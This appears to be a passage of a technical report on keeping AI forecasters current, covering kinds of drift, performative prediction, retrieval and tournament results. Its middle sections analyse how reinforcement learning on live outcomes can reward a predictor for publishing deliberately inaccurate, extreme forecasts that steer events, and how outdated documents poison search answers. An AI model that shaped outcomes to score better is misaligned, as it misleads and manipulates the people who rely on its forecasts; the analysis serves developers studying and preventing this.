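Here ω runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when people are less sure how the bank makes decisions. In March 2022, the surprise in the announcement was 0.13 points, and forecasters expected inflation to be 1.03 points above target. With ω = 1, people should have raised their estimate of the bank's response by about an eighth of a point of interest per point of inflation. By September 2023, the accumulated surprises implied an increase of 0.54 with ω = 1, or 0.27 with ω = 0.5. These rough calculations suggest that learning from the bank's actions explains a substantial part of the shift.

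It isn't clear whether the Federal Reserve's behaviour changed, because the paper does not estimate its actual response. Forecasters may have misjudged an unchanged policy because years of low inflation gave them little chance to see it in use. Either way, they had the current facts but needed outcomes to correct how they predicted policy from them. Using a sample that starts in 1985, Bauer, Pflueger and Sunderam also found in *Perceptions about Monetary Policy* that forecasters revise their view of the bank's policy in response to its actions.

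A written explanation can sometimes do the same job sooner. *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data* (Yi, Mehra and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare the minutes of successive Federal Reserve meetings from 2010 to 2024 and flag major policy changes. The model found 77% of 26 known shifts, and 87% of its alarms were correct. The best method that used only economic and market data found 65%, with 71% of its alarms correct.

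The comparison probably favours text, because the list consists of shifts in monetary policy, which central banks tend to announce, and the language model may have been trained on later accounts of the same shifts. A forecaster can also know that policy has changed without knowing the new probabilities. Reading that the bank will tolerate more inflation is not enough to know that 80% should become 40%. Forecasters in 2021 could also read the Federal Reserve's statements, but they still waited for it to act.

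An explanation can be useful even if it only gives the date of a change. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, 2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of 30 cases in which the relation between input and outcome switched partway through. The models' errors jumped at the switch and then fell as new cases arrived, even though their weights did not change. Models that received the date of the switch recovered faster than those that had to infer it.

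### The causes of a changed mapping

The outcome mapping can change even when the process that produces the outcome does not. To separate such cases, Barboza and colleagues classify drift by the part of the causal system that changed. Their five types are easiest to see in the central-bank example:

| Type of drift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | How often an outside cause takes each value | Oil shocks become more common |
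| Endogenous | How one variable in the system affects another | Wage rises push up inflation more than before |
| Confounder | A variable that influences both the evidence and the outcome | Unemployment, which affects both inflation and the bank's decisions, rises |
| Target | How the outcome responds to its direct causes | The bank becomes more tolerant of inflation |
| Structural | Which variables affect which others | The bank starts to take house prices into account |

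Barboza and colleagues associate exogenous drift with a change in the inputs, P(X), and the other four types with a change in the mapping from inputs to outcome, P(Y|X). But two of those four, endogenous and confounder drift, leave the relation between the outcome and its full set of direct causes unchanged, so a model that receives all those causes as inputs can keep using what it has learned. Target drift changes that relation, and so does structural drift when the outcome gains or loses a cause.

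Whether a model faces mapping drift can therefore depend on which inputs it receives. Suppose that after a high inflation reading, the bank raises rates 90% of the time when unemployment is low and 10% of the time when it is high. Unemployment used to be low for seven in eight of these readings and is now low for three in eight. The bank's policy hasn't changed, but it now raises rates after 40% of high inflation readings instead of 80%. A model has to learn a new mapping if inflation is its only input, but if it also receives unemployment, it needs only the latest figure.

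*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the frequent changes in the mapping in tabular data to missing variables like these and to hidden confounders. A developer should therefore check whether an extra input would make the old mapping work again before collecting fresh outcomes.

The types of drift are hard to tell apart from data alone. Barboza and colleagues simulated each type and tracked the inputs, an estimate of the mapping, and the accuracy of a simple classifier. As expected, target drift changed the estimated mapping but not the inputs. But exogenous drift also changed the estimated mapping, even though every cause still had the same effect. In one simulated system, target drift barely reduced accuracy because the inputs included later effects of the outcome, which revealed what the outcome was. Barboza and colleagues caution that such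 patterns may not identify the cause of real drift, especially when some variables are hidden.

### Facts a model has but does not use

A model can also give an outdated answer even when its weights contain the newer fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) calls this parametric temporal conflict. The model tends to give the old answer to a plain question such as "Who is the head of state?" but the newer one when the question includes a date. One possible reason is that the training data contain far more text about the person who held the post for longer.

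Hossain and colleagues tested four open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters on 8,746 changes of office-holder, from heads of state to football coaches. They excluded cases where a model gave the newer name too low a probability even with a date. Conflict occurred in 4% to 10% of the remaining cases. Adding a short date prefix to the question recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts, while an instruction to give the most up-to-date answer recovered it in only 15% to 42%.

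The date prefix's high success rate is partly due to the definition of a conflict, which required that a similar cue had already led the model to give the newer name. An experiment on the models' internal activity provides better evidence that the newer fact was present. The researchers copied the activity at one layer from a run with a dated question into a run with the plain question. At the most effective layer, this switched the answer in 72% to 85% of conflicts.

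Conflict explains only a minority of the outdated answers. The models preferred the older name in a little over half of all 8,746 cases. By the paper's counts, conflict accounts for about one in eight of these for Llama 3.1 8B and about one in fifty for the smallest model. An automatic detector was little better than chance at finding the conflicts, so a developer cannot easily tell which answers a date would correct. Still, a developer can easily try putting a date in the prompt or supplying a current document, and neither requires the outcomes of the model's own forecasts.

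### Which changes call for fresh outcomes?

Only mapping drift creates a direct demand for fresh outcomes. This matters for safety because the deployed model's own forecasts may have influenced those outcomes. A document can supply a missing fact, such as the chairman's name or the latest inflation figure, if the search finds the right one and the model uses it.

A change in the link between evidence and outcome doesn't always require training on outcomes either. An extra input or a good explanation may be enough, and a developer can sometimes put resolved cases in the prompt, as Dudley and colleagues did. The pressure to train on outcomes is strongest when the process behind the outcome has changed, nobody has explained how, and the effect is too complicated for a model to pick up from a few examples.

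Some evidence suggests that the two problems favour different methods of updating. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one small language model. In one test the model had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia, and in another it had to predict from companies' annual reports whether their shares would rise over the next 30 days. A method that rewrote the prompt scored highest on the changed facts but did worse on share prices in later years. A method that trained the model while keeping it close to its previous version raised accuracy on later years' share prices from around 50% to about 62%, but it roughly halved the model's score on Wikipedia facts that had not changed.

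In practice, developers can't fully separate fresh facts from fresh outcomes, because news reports contain both. In his October statement, Warsh gave his time in office, described inflation as elevated, and announced that the committee had left rates unchanged. A report of that statement can correct a stale fact, supply evidence for the next forecast, and provide a resolved case for learning how evidence relates to outcomes. The news-search instructions in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training forecasting agents, warn against queries such as one for the Federal Reserve's September 2025 rate decision, because the results could reveal the answer.

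Later articles about mortgage rates or bond prices also reveal what the bank did, so removing every report of the decision would not keep the outcome out of the training data. A developer who trains a model on recent news only to update its facts will therefore also train it on recent outcomes, including any that its own forecasts affected. Ordinary training on text can still teach the model a link between evidence and outcome that its forecasts helped create, even though it does not score those forecasts against the outcomes as online training does.

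## How can training on fresh outcomes reward a predictor for its own influence?

Training on fresh outcomes rewards a predictor for its own influence when the training method credits a forecast for making the event easier to predict. Training methods differ in whether they give this credit, even when they use the same outcomes and scoring rule.

### A forecast that investors read

Suppose investors follow a model's forecasts of whether start-ups will raise their next round of funding. If the model gives a start-up no chance, most investors stay away and its real chance is 20%. If the model announces that success is certain, investors rush in and the chance is 80%. In between, a published forecast p makes the probability of success

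q(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

The forecast is a fixed point if p = q(p). That requires 0.4p = 0.2, so the only fixed point is 50%.

The expected Brier score is again the loss from uncertainty plus the loss from error, q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Substituting q(p) gives

L(p) = 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p)

| Published forecast | True chance after publication | Loss from uncertainty | Loss from error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
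| 0% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.192 | 0.026 | 0.218 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The only accurate forecast has the worst expected score. A forecast of 0% or 100% is off by 20 percentage points, which worsens the expected score by 0.04, but announcing it also makes the outcome more predictable, which improves the score by 0.09.

This result holds only when the forecast strongly influences the outcome. If the fixed point stays at 50% but the slope of q is 0.4 instead of 0.6, announcing 100% produces a true chance of 70% and an expected score of 0.30, which is worse than the score for honestly announcing 50%. When the fixed point is exactly 50%, announcing 0% or 100% scores better than announcing 50% only if the slope is above one half.

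### Stability and optimality

Perfect accuracy and the best possible score are different targets once a forecast affects its subject. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave each a formal definition. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people respond to a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on that distribution:

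PR(θ) = E[loss of θ on data from D(θ)]

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own deployment produced. In the start-up example, a forecast of 50% is stable, because half the start-ups then succeed and no other forecast fits those results better. The optimal forecasts are 0% and 100%.

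The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) splits performative risk into a part that a model can lower by learning, which means fitting the world as it is now, and a part that it can lower by steering, which means moving the world to where the model's loss is lower. Suppose the current forecast is 50%, half the start-ups succeed, and the developer considers forecasting 100% instead. If half the start-ups still succeeded, the loss would rise from 0.25 to 0.50. But publishing the new forecast raises the success rate to 80%, which cuts the loss by 0.30 to 0.20. The new forecast therefore has a lower loss than the old one, and all of the improvement comes from steering.

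A stable forecast can still do harm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected there never contradict the model. A bank whose high interest rates cause some defaults may see exactly the default rate it predicted.

### How inaccurate is the best-scoring forecast?

The start-up example is deliberately extreme, but Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the problem is general. They consider an expert, human or AI, who knows how each possible report would change the probabilities and picks the report with the best expected score. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they construct cases where there is only one fixed point and some other report has a better expected score. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, if the response to forecasts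 is a smooth random function, the best report is almost never a fixed point between 0 and 1.

Even weak influence causes some error when the fixed point is away from 50%. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If the coin would land heads 70% of the time without the forecast's effect, and each point of forecast above 50% adds a fifth of a point to the chance of heads, the stable forecast is 75%. The optimal forecast is about 83%, although the true chance of heads after that forecast is only about 77%.

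When a forecast covers two outcomes, is scored with the Brier score, and shifts the true probability linearly with a slope of at most one half, the best-scoring forecast can be off by up to half the slope. A slope of 0.2 can therefore produce an error of 10 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 948 randomly generated responses. The average straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. These are toy settings, and nobody knows what slopes are typical of real forecasts.

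A different scoring rule can reduce the error. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best report as close to the truth as desired. But under these rules, the penalty for a given mistake varies enormously between, for example, forecasts near 50% and forecasts near 67%, so a model trained with one might predict poorly wherever the penalty is small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength.

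Sometimes no forecast can be accurate. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe a stylised Covid-19 example. If the forecast puts the chance of many infections above 50%, the government imposes distancing and few people are infected. Otherwise it does nothing and many are. Either way, the forecast is wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by giving one forecast for distancing and another for no distancing, and both can be right. But Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules do not in general reward correct forecasts here, because the forecasts can still affect which policy the government picks, and therefore which forecast is scored.

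All these results describe the forecast that would score best. Whether training finds that forecast depends on how it uses the outcomes.

### Supervised training treats the outcome as given

In supervised training, the developer adjusts the model to fit outcomes that have already occurred. Suppose the model publishes 90% for many similar start-ups and 74% of them succeed. A model retrained on those results forecasts 74%. After it publishes that forecast, 64.4% succeed, so the next version forecasts 64.4%, and the one after that 58.6%. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 50%. The first forecast raised the success rate well above 50%, but retraining doesn't reward the model for that and only corrects the forecast because 90% was too high.

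The same thing happens when the developer updates the model in small steps. For an outcome Y, the derivative of (p − Y)² with respect to p, holding Y fixed, is 2(p − Y). Its average is 2(p − q(p)). The derivative of the full expected score has an extra term, because p also changes q:

L′(p) = 2(p − q(p)) + q′(p)(1 − 2p)

At a forecast of 90%, the accuracy term is 2 × 0.16 = 0.32, which pushes the forecast down. The influence term is 0.6 × (−0.8) = −0.48, which pushes it up. The two terms sum to −0.16, so an update that includes both raises the forecast. Supervised training uses only the accuracy term, so it lowers the forecast.

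In an online essay, Treutlein and Hudson analyse this difference as a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when computing a derivative. With a stop-gradient on the true probability, the derivative of any smooth proper score is

g′(p)(q(p) − p)

where g′(p) depends on the scoring rule and equals 2 for the Brier score. (Scores here are better when higher, so the sign is reversed.) The expression is zero at every fixed point. With small enough steps, a forecast that starts near a fixed point converges to it, provided g′ is positive and the slope of q is below 1 there. Ordinary online gradient training has this stop-gradient built in, because the training program computes the derivative after the outcome has arrived.

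Supervised training can still settle on a bad outcome, although it does not select that outcome because it scores well. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts a bank run, with fixed points (forecasts that are accurate once published) at 10%, 60% and 90%. With their formula, repeated retraining leads to 10% from any starting forecast below 60% and to 90% from any above it, so the starting forecast determines whether a run becomes likely.

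Retraining may also fail to converge. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges when people's response to a change in the model is weak enough and the loss function is suitably curved. Farina and Perdomo recall a case outside those conditions in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), where any forecast above 50% prevents the event and any other forecast causes it. Full retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 0% and 100% forever.

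Farina and Perdomo show that a developer can avoid this problem by choosing at random among the successive models that a "no-regret" algorithm produces. Such an algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, and gradient descent is a common example when the loss is convex. This mixture of models is approximately stable however people respond to it. In the alternating case, the predictions from gradient descent with small steps would hover around 50%.

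### Reinforcement learning can credit the effect

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the training program samples a forecast from the model, observes a reward, and makes forecasts with high rewards more likely. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes supervised fine-tuning, which fits outputs to labelled targets, from reinforcement learning, which optimises the expected reward of sampled trajectories. The reinforcement learning update therefore doesn't depend on why a reward was high.

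Suppose the start-up model sometimes publishes 50% and sometimes 90%, and its reward is the negative Brier score of each forecast. The 50% forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.25, and the 90% forecasts average 0.218, so training makes the 90% forecasts more common even though they are 16 points too high. With small updates, training moves the forecast to 100% if it starts above 50% and to 0% if it starts below. This can happen without the model planning to influence investors or understanding that it does.

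Treutlein and Hudson reach the same conclusion for two standard methods. Policy-gradient training, which adjusts the probabilities of sampled answers, follows the full derivative when each forecast's reward depends on its own effect. Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each possible answer, converges to a performatively optimal answer if it learns to estimate those rewards correctly.

The signal can be faint compared with the noise in individual outcomes. A forecast of 90% loses either 0.01 or 0.81, so it takes nearly 500 such forecasts for the advantage of 0.032 over an honest forecast to reach twice its standard error. If the influence were weaker, it would take many more.

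A selection step can also add this incentive to supervised training. If a developer tries two versions of the start-up model on separate sets of start-ups and keeps the one with the better live score, the version that predicts 90% will usually beat the one that predicts 50%. Even if both versions learned by ordinary supervised training, their live scores partly reflect how their predictions affected the start-ups.

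Krueger and colleagues tested a similar case. Their learner predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other less variable on the next round, which lowered future loss. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this, but those trained with an outer loop that copied the best-scoring learners often did.

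Training on settled events does not reward a new model for its own influence, whichever method the developer uses, because the influence term is zero. If 74% of last year's start-ups succeeded after the old model published a forecast of 90%, a new model trained on those records learns to predict 74%. This holds for supervised training and for reinforcement learning with an unbiased update. The 74% includes any effect the old model's forecast had on the start-ups. Training can reward influence only when the forecast being scored also helped to produce the outcome.

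### Several forecasts, one outcome

Developers who train language models often sample several answers to the same question and reward each one relative to the others. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did this with four forecasts per question for some of their models. In one version, they subtracted the group's average reward from each forecast's reward.

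Suppose the developer publishes one forecast from the group, chosen at random, and scores all of them against the resulting event. The following derivation is made here and does not come from a published source. For two forecasts a and b in the group, the difference between their rewards is

−(a − Y)² + (b − Y)² = (a − b)(2Y − a − b)

If all the forecasts lie close to some value p, the published one does too, so Y averages roughly q(p), and a + b is roughly 2p. The expected difference is then approximately

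2(a − b)(q(p) − p)

Training therefore favours the higher forecast when q(p) is above p and the lower one when q(p) is below p. To first order, this moves the predictor in the same direction as supervised training, and in the start-up example it leads to 50%. The published forecast may well have made the event more predictable, but every forecast in the group benefited, so the gain cancels when the program compares them.

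The gain returns if each forecast has its own audience and outcome. Suppose the model gives slightly different forecasts to similar start-ups with separate investors, and the training program compares their rewards. Forecast a now leads to a success rate of q(a), and forecast b to q(b). The expected difference in reward becomes

L(b) − L(a) ≈ 0.4(a − b)(p − 0.5)

Above 50% the higher forecast wins, and below 50% the lower one does, so training moves towards the extremes.

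The cancellation can also fail when the forecasts are far apart. Suppose a group contains forecasts of 50% and 90%, and the developer always publishes the more confident one. The success rate is then 74%, and when both forecasts are scored on that shared outcome, the 90% forecast has a loss of 0.218 and the 50% forecast has a loss of 0.25. The 90% forecast scores better only because it was published, since its loss would have been 0.41 if the developer had published the 50% forecast.

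The choice of baseline, the amount subtracted from each reward, also matters. Turtel and colleagues' most accurate model used a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of the group's average. An estimate made before the event does not change with the outcome, so subtracting it does not remove the reward a forecast gains by influencing that outcome. If the developer publishes only one of several sampled forecasts, only that forecast's update includes the gain, and the updates for the others dilute it.

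### Overconfidence without influence

Forecasts can also drift to 0% or 100% for a reason that has nothing to do with influence. The standard version of group-based training, called GRPO, divides each relative reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the forecasts lie close together, that standard deviation is proportional to how far the group was from the outcome. Dividing by it makes a large miss count no more than a small one. Each success then pushes the forecasts up as hard as each failure pushes them down, and the average push is proportional to

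q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

An event with a fixed 70% chance would push the forecast towards 100%, even if nobody read the forecast. In the start-up example, the same division would push forecasts away from 50% despite the shared outcome, so the cancellation derived above holds only without the division.

Turtel and colleagues saw this kind of overconfidence in practice. After training with standard GRPO and no extra safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without the division. The training questions had already resolved, so influence cannot explain the difference. *AlphaBet* (2026) analyses the same problem for questions with more than two outcomes and finds that the division makes probabilities worse but leaves accuracy largely unchanged. A developer who sees forecasts becoming extreme should therefore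 check the reward calculation before concluding that the model has learned to influence events.

### What the influence channel needs

A predictor's influence enters its training only if people read its forecasts, the forecasts affect the events, and the outcomes become part of the data or score used to train it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner credit a 1954 paper by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani with distinguishing private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. The paper showed that a public prediction can still come true if the outcome responds to it continuously.

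A public prediction affects the outcome only if people act on it. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a study of prediction markets, argues that a price changes behaviour when people take it as evidence of informed consensus and it becomes common knowledge. In an election, a candidate who looks certain to win may attract support, or supporters may stay at home because the result seems settled.

The size of the effect depends on how much the forecaster influences the outcome. *Performative Power* (2022) argues that a firm can steer people towards data it prefers only if its predictions have enough power over their behaviour. Treutlein and Hudson give a formula for a market in which the event responds to a weighted average of many forecasts. If the response has a slope of 0.6 and a trader has 5% of the weight, a best-scoring forecast of 90% differs from the true chance by only 1.2 percentage points.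 A single model that everyone consults is not limited to such a small share of the weight.

For training to reward a predictor's influence, decisions based on its forecasts must also change the outcomes themselves. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish several feedback loops, including one in which a decision changes the outcome and one in which it only determines which outcomes enter the data. High interest rates are an example of the first, because they change whether borrowers default. Loan refusals are an example of the second, because the lender never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Refusals can bias the model's data without making its forecasts come true.

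Continuous training on live events can therefore meet one condition without the others. *FutureWorld* feeds real outcomes back into training every day and scores all the sampled forecasts for a question against the same result. One of its sample questions is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F on a given day, an outcome that no published forecast could change.

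## Can retrieval and in-context updating take the place of retraining?

Search can replace retraining when a model only lacks a fact and a current document supplies it. Recent cases or notes in the prompt can also help a frozen model adjust to some changes in how inputs relate to outcomes. But if a developer chooses those notes by how the model's published forecasts turned out, the model's influence on events can enter its prompt instead of its weights.

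### How a frozen model takes in new information

A model with a search tool answers questions in a loop that leaves its weights unchanged. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop formally. The model writes a search query based on the question, the search engine returns documents, and the system adds them to the prompt. The model then searches again or answers. The loop ends when the model judges the evidence sufficient or uses up its budget.

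Forecasting systems often use separate models for searching and forecasting. Mantic, a forecasting company, describes its system in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. For a question such as whether the United States will attack Venezuela before 2026, research agents look for news of military movements, presidential statements and the state of Venezuela's economy. They summarise what they find in a prompt for a second model, which describes several scenarios, each with its own distribution over when the attack might happen. The system then calculates the probability of an attack before the deadline.

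In-context updating goes further, because the system keeps information from one question and supplies it with later ones. This could be recent cases with their results, notes on what has worked, or a record of past errors. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count a lasting memory, a library of skills or a revised prompt as continual learning because each changes how the system handles later questions, even though the weights stay the same. They distinguish these from ordinary search, which can improve one answer but usually leaves the system unchanged afterwards.

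| Added to the prompt | What it can mend | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Current documents | Missing or outdated facts | None |
| Notes on a question that is still open | Outdated evidence on that question | None |
| Recent cases with their results | Simple changes in the outcome mapping | Those of any similar events |
| A record of the model's past errors | Repeated biases, and some changes in the outcome mapping | Those of events the model forecast |

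Take the central bank that used to raise rates after 80% of high inflation readings and now does so after 40%. A search for the latest reading leaves the forecast at 80%. Suppose the developer adds ten recent cases to the prompt, four of which ended in a rise, and the model gives its old belief the same weight as ten cases. Its new forecast is

(8 + 4) / (10 + 10) = 60%

The extra Brier loss falls from (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16 to (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04. With thirty recent cases, of which twelve were rises, the forecast would be 50% and the extra loss 0.01. Real language models do not follow this formula exactly, and learning a mapping that depends on dozens of variables would take far more cases than estimating a single number.

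### Old documents

Search can also return a document that used to be right. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 "knowledge reversals", questions whose correct answer has changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. The paper pairs each question with one document that supports the current answer and one that supports the old answer, both based on official sources that carry a date.

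Without documents, all twelve models tested scored at or near full marks on medical reversals from years before their training. They did worse on recent reversals, with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 87%, GPT-4o 76% and a small Llama model 64%. The recent questions may have been harder for other reasons, but the pattern is what stale knowledge would produce, and it gives developers a reason to add search.

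Ahmed and colleagues then gave each model the outdated document for questions it had answered correctly without help. They call an answer poisoned if it then became wrong. With no instruction to trust the document, 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's were poisoned. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their own answers, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Under that instruction, rates for four open models ranged from 17% to 91% depending on the model and the subject, and were lowest for software questions. In a separate stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right. Models followed the matching current documents in 97% to 100% of trials.

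The figures for prompts with the instruction partly measure whether the model follows it, so the 30% and 37% are better guides to ordinary search. Even those come from about fifty questions per model, and the model saw only the old document, whereas a good search engine would often return a current one too. But the test covers only questions the model could already answer correctly. A model trained before the change doesn't have the right answer to compare with the old document, so as a frozen model ages, it depends more on its search engine and is less able to detect when the engine fails.

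Telling models the date of the question changed their answers only modestly in a test by Ahmed and colleagues. For 50 of the reversals, they kept the old document the same and changed only the stated date of the question, so that the document was still valid in one version and superseded in the other. When the prompt also said when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and Llama's 70-billion-parameter model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Large models can apply an expiry date if someone finds it and includes it in the prompt.

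A developer can also rank the documents before the model reads them. When each search returned one current document and two outdated ones, a ranking method that favoured recent documents cut poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The method helped little when the documents had no dates, and wrong dates could push the outdated documents to the top.

### Conflicting pages

The newest page does not always have the right answer. For example, a model might be asked who has won the Grammy for Album of the Year most often. A page from before February 2024 may describe a tie between two sound engineers, which was correct at the time but has since been broken. A page from 2026 may say that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists, which is true but answers a narrower question. Hu and colleagues use this example to explain why some tests of search are too easy. Nearly all the misleading pages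 in those tests are older than the right one, so a model can succeed by always picking the latest.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 models, with and without web search, on questions about fast-changing facts. Search improved the overall accuracy of every model, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Without search | With search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 21.5 |
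| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% | 30.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% | 22.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% | 23.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% | 2.1 |

These questions are harder than most that users ask. Experts rewrote the questions in the hardest group until leading models consistently failed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on that group, at 56.2%. On the easiest group, GPT-5.4 with search answered 85.7% correctly.

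To find out why the models failed, the researchers checked whether each search had returned the information needed, then reran the model with only the pages that contained the answer. If it succeeded with those pages but failed when the other pages were added back, they classed the failure as distraction. For the two strongest models, most failures came after the search had found the evidence, mainly because conflicting pages distracted them. A better search engine would not fix those errors, but search tools can still matter elsewhere, since GPT-5.4 did substantially worse with outside tools than with its own.

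Some of the benchmark's recorded answers had also gone out of date. In 76% of the cases where the recorded answer was at fault, the true answer had changed since someone wrote it down.

These tests cover facts that somebody has already published. A forecaster has to find the current facts and then judge what will follow from them. Errors in the facts carry over into the forecast, and an outdated mapping from facts to outcomes adds more errors.

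### Changing the prompt or changing the weights

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, compares ways of updating a model under one procedure. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, went through a series of stages. At each stage it received new training material, and the researchers then tested it on every stage, including those still to come. This gives a measure of whether earlier learning helps later:

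forward transfer = accuracy on the next stage before training on it − accuracy of the original model on that stage

The eight methods fall into four families:

- **Prompt methods.** GEPA rewrites the prompt, tests the new versions and keeps the best. ACE maintains a written playbook of advice.
- **Supervised training.** SFT trains on correct answers. SDFT also keeps the model close to its previous version.
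- **Reinforcement learning.** GRPO and SDPO sample answers from the model and train it to prefer those that score well.
- **Compression.** Cartridges stores material in a small add-on, and In-place TTT makes temporary changes for each input.

In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then about biology. GEPA learned the finance task quickly, improving performance by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above the original model's level on all three tasks. But this forgetting is less serious for a prompt than for weights, because a developer can save the finance prompt and restore it for finance questions.

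The second experiment used facts that had changed between four monthly copies of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026. For each interval, the researchers trained the model on 500 changed facts and tested it on 50 changed facts and 50 unchanged ones. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, reaching 0.24 in the last interval, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Its prompts were selected using only changed facts, so nothing in the procedure guarded against this drop. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model on changed facts, with a best gain of 6.2 points, and did not lower the score on unchanged ones.

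On that basis the paper concludes that online reinforcement learning adapts best to changed facts. The margin is thin, since 6.2 points on a test of 50 facts is about three facts. The researchers also found that many of the "changes" were only edits to formatting or wording. They removed these, gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, and ran the test again. In the cleaned version, GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 in the last interval, against 0.17 for the untrained model. The paper names no other method that clearly beat the untrained model. The heavy damage SDFT did to stable facts in the original test disappeared in the cleaned version.

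The third experiment, predicting share prices from annual reports, is closer to a change in the outcome mapping. The model trained on one year at a time from 2015 to 2020. GRPO and both prompt methods became worse on future years. GEPA mostly added generic advice about reading financial reports. SDFT's rise to about 62% on future years is the best evidence that some drift requires changing the weights. But each year had only 50 test reports, and by the end only one future year remained. A score of 62% on 50 reports has a standard error of about 7 points, so the gap between SDFT and guessing could be partly luck.

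These experiments provide little evidence about whether search can replace retraining, because none of the eight methods could search. Each had to store the new facts in advance, in the prompt or elsewhere. A score of 0.22 on changed facts is poor compared with how reliably models use a current document when they have one, although the two tests are too different for an exact comparison. Looking facts up seems the better remedy when somebody has written them down. The results weakly favour training when the model must learn a noisy and changing mapping.

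In this paper, "online" also has a narrower meaning than it does when people worry about predictions influencing outcomes. GRPO and SDPO trained on answers the model had just produced, but the researchers scored those answers against existing labels, so the model's predictions could not have changed a Wikipedia entry or a share price from 2018.

### Forecasting bots

The best evidence that forecasters can do without retraining comes from tournaments. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier they had won by 20.03 points. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome.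 On a yes/no question, a lead of 20.03 points means giving the true outcome about 22% more probability than the other team, while a lead of 0.26 means about 0.3% more.

The result is for the best bots as a team. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points.

Many of the successful bots were probably unmodified models with search and a good deal of other software added. According to Thinking Machines, the best method up to March 2026 was to combine an off-the-shelf language model with research tailored to forecasting. Mantic used that method to beat both the Metaculus community's combined forecast and most professional forecasters in an autumn 2025 tournament, without training a model of its own. The winner of Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament ran several news and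 web searches in parallel and combined forecasts from commercial models. Simpler designs did less well. Metaculus's own bots gave an unmodified model one search and one standard prompt, and the best of them came 18th out of 173.

Mantic has since trained a forecaster on settled questions, which allows a rough comparison between research and training. With Mantic's research and tools, the model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 38.6 before training and 45.8 after, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without the research and tools, training added about 3 points, and the trained model never reached the score that the untrained model had with them. Research and tools therefore improved this model's forecasts more than training did, but training improved them further even when the model had both.

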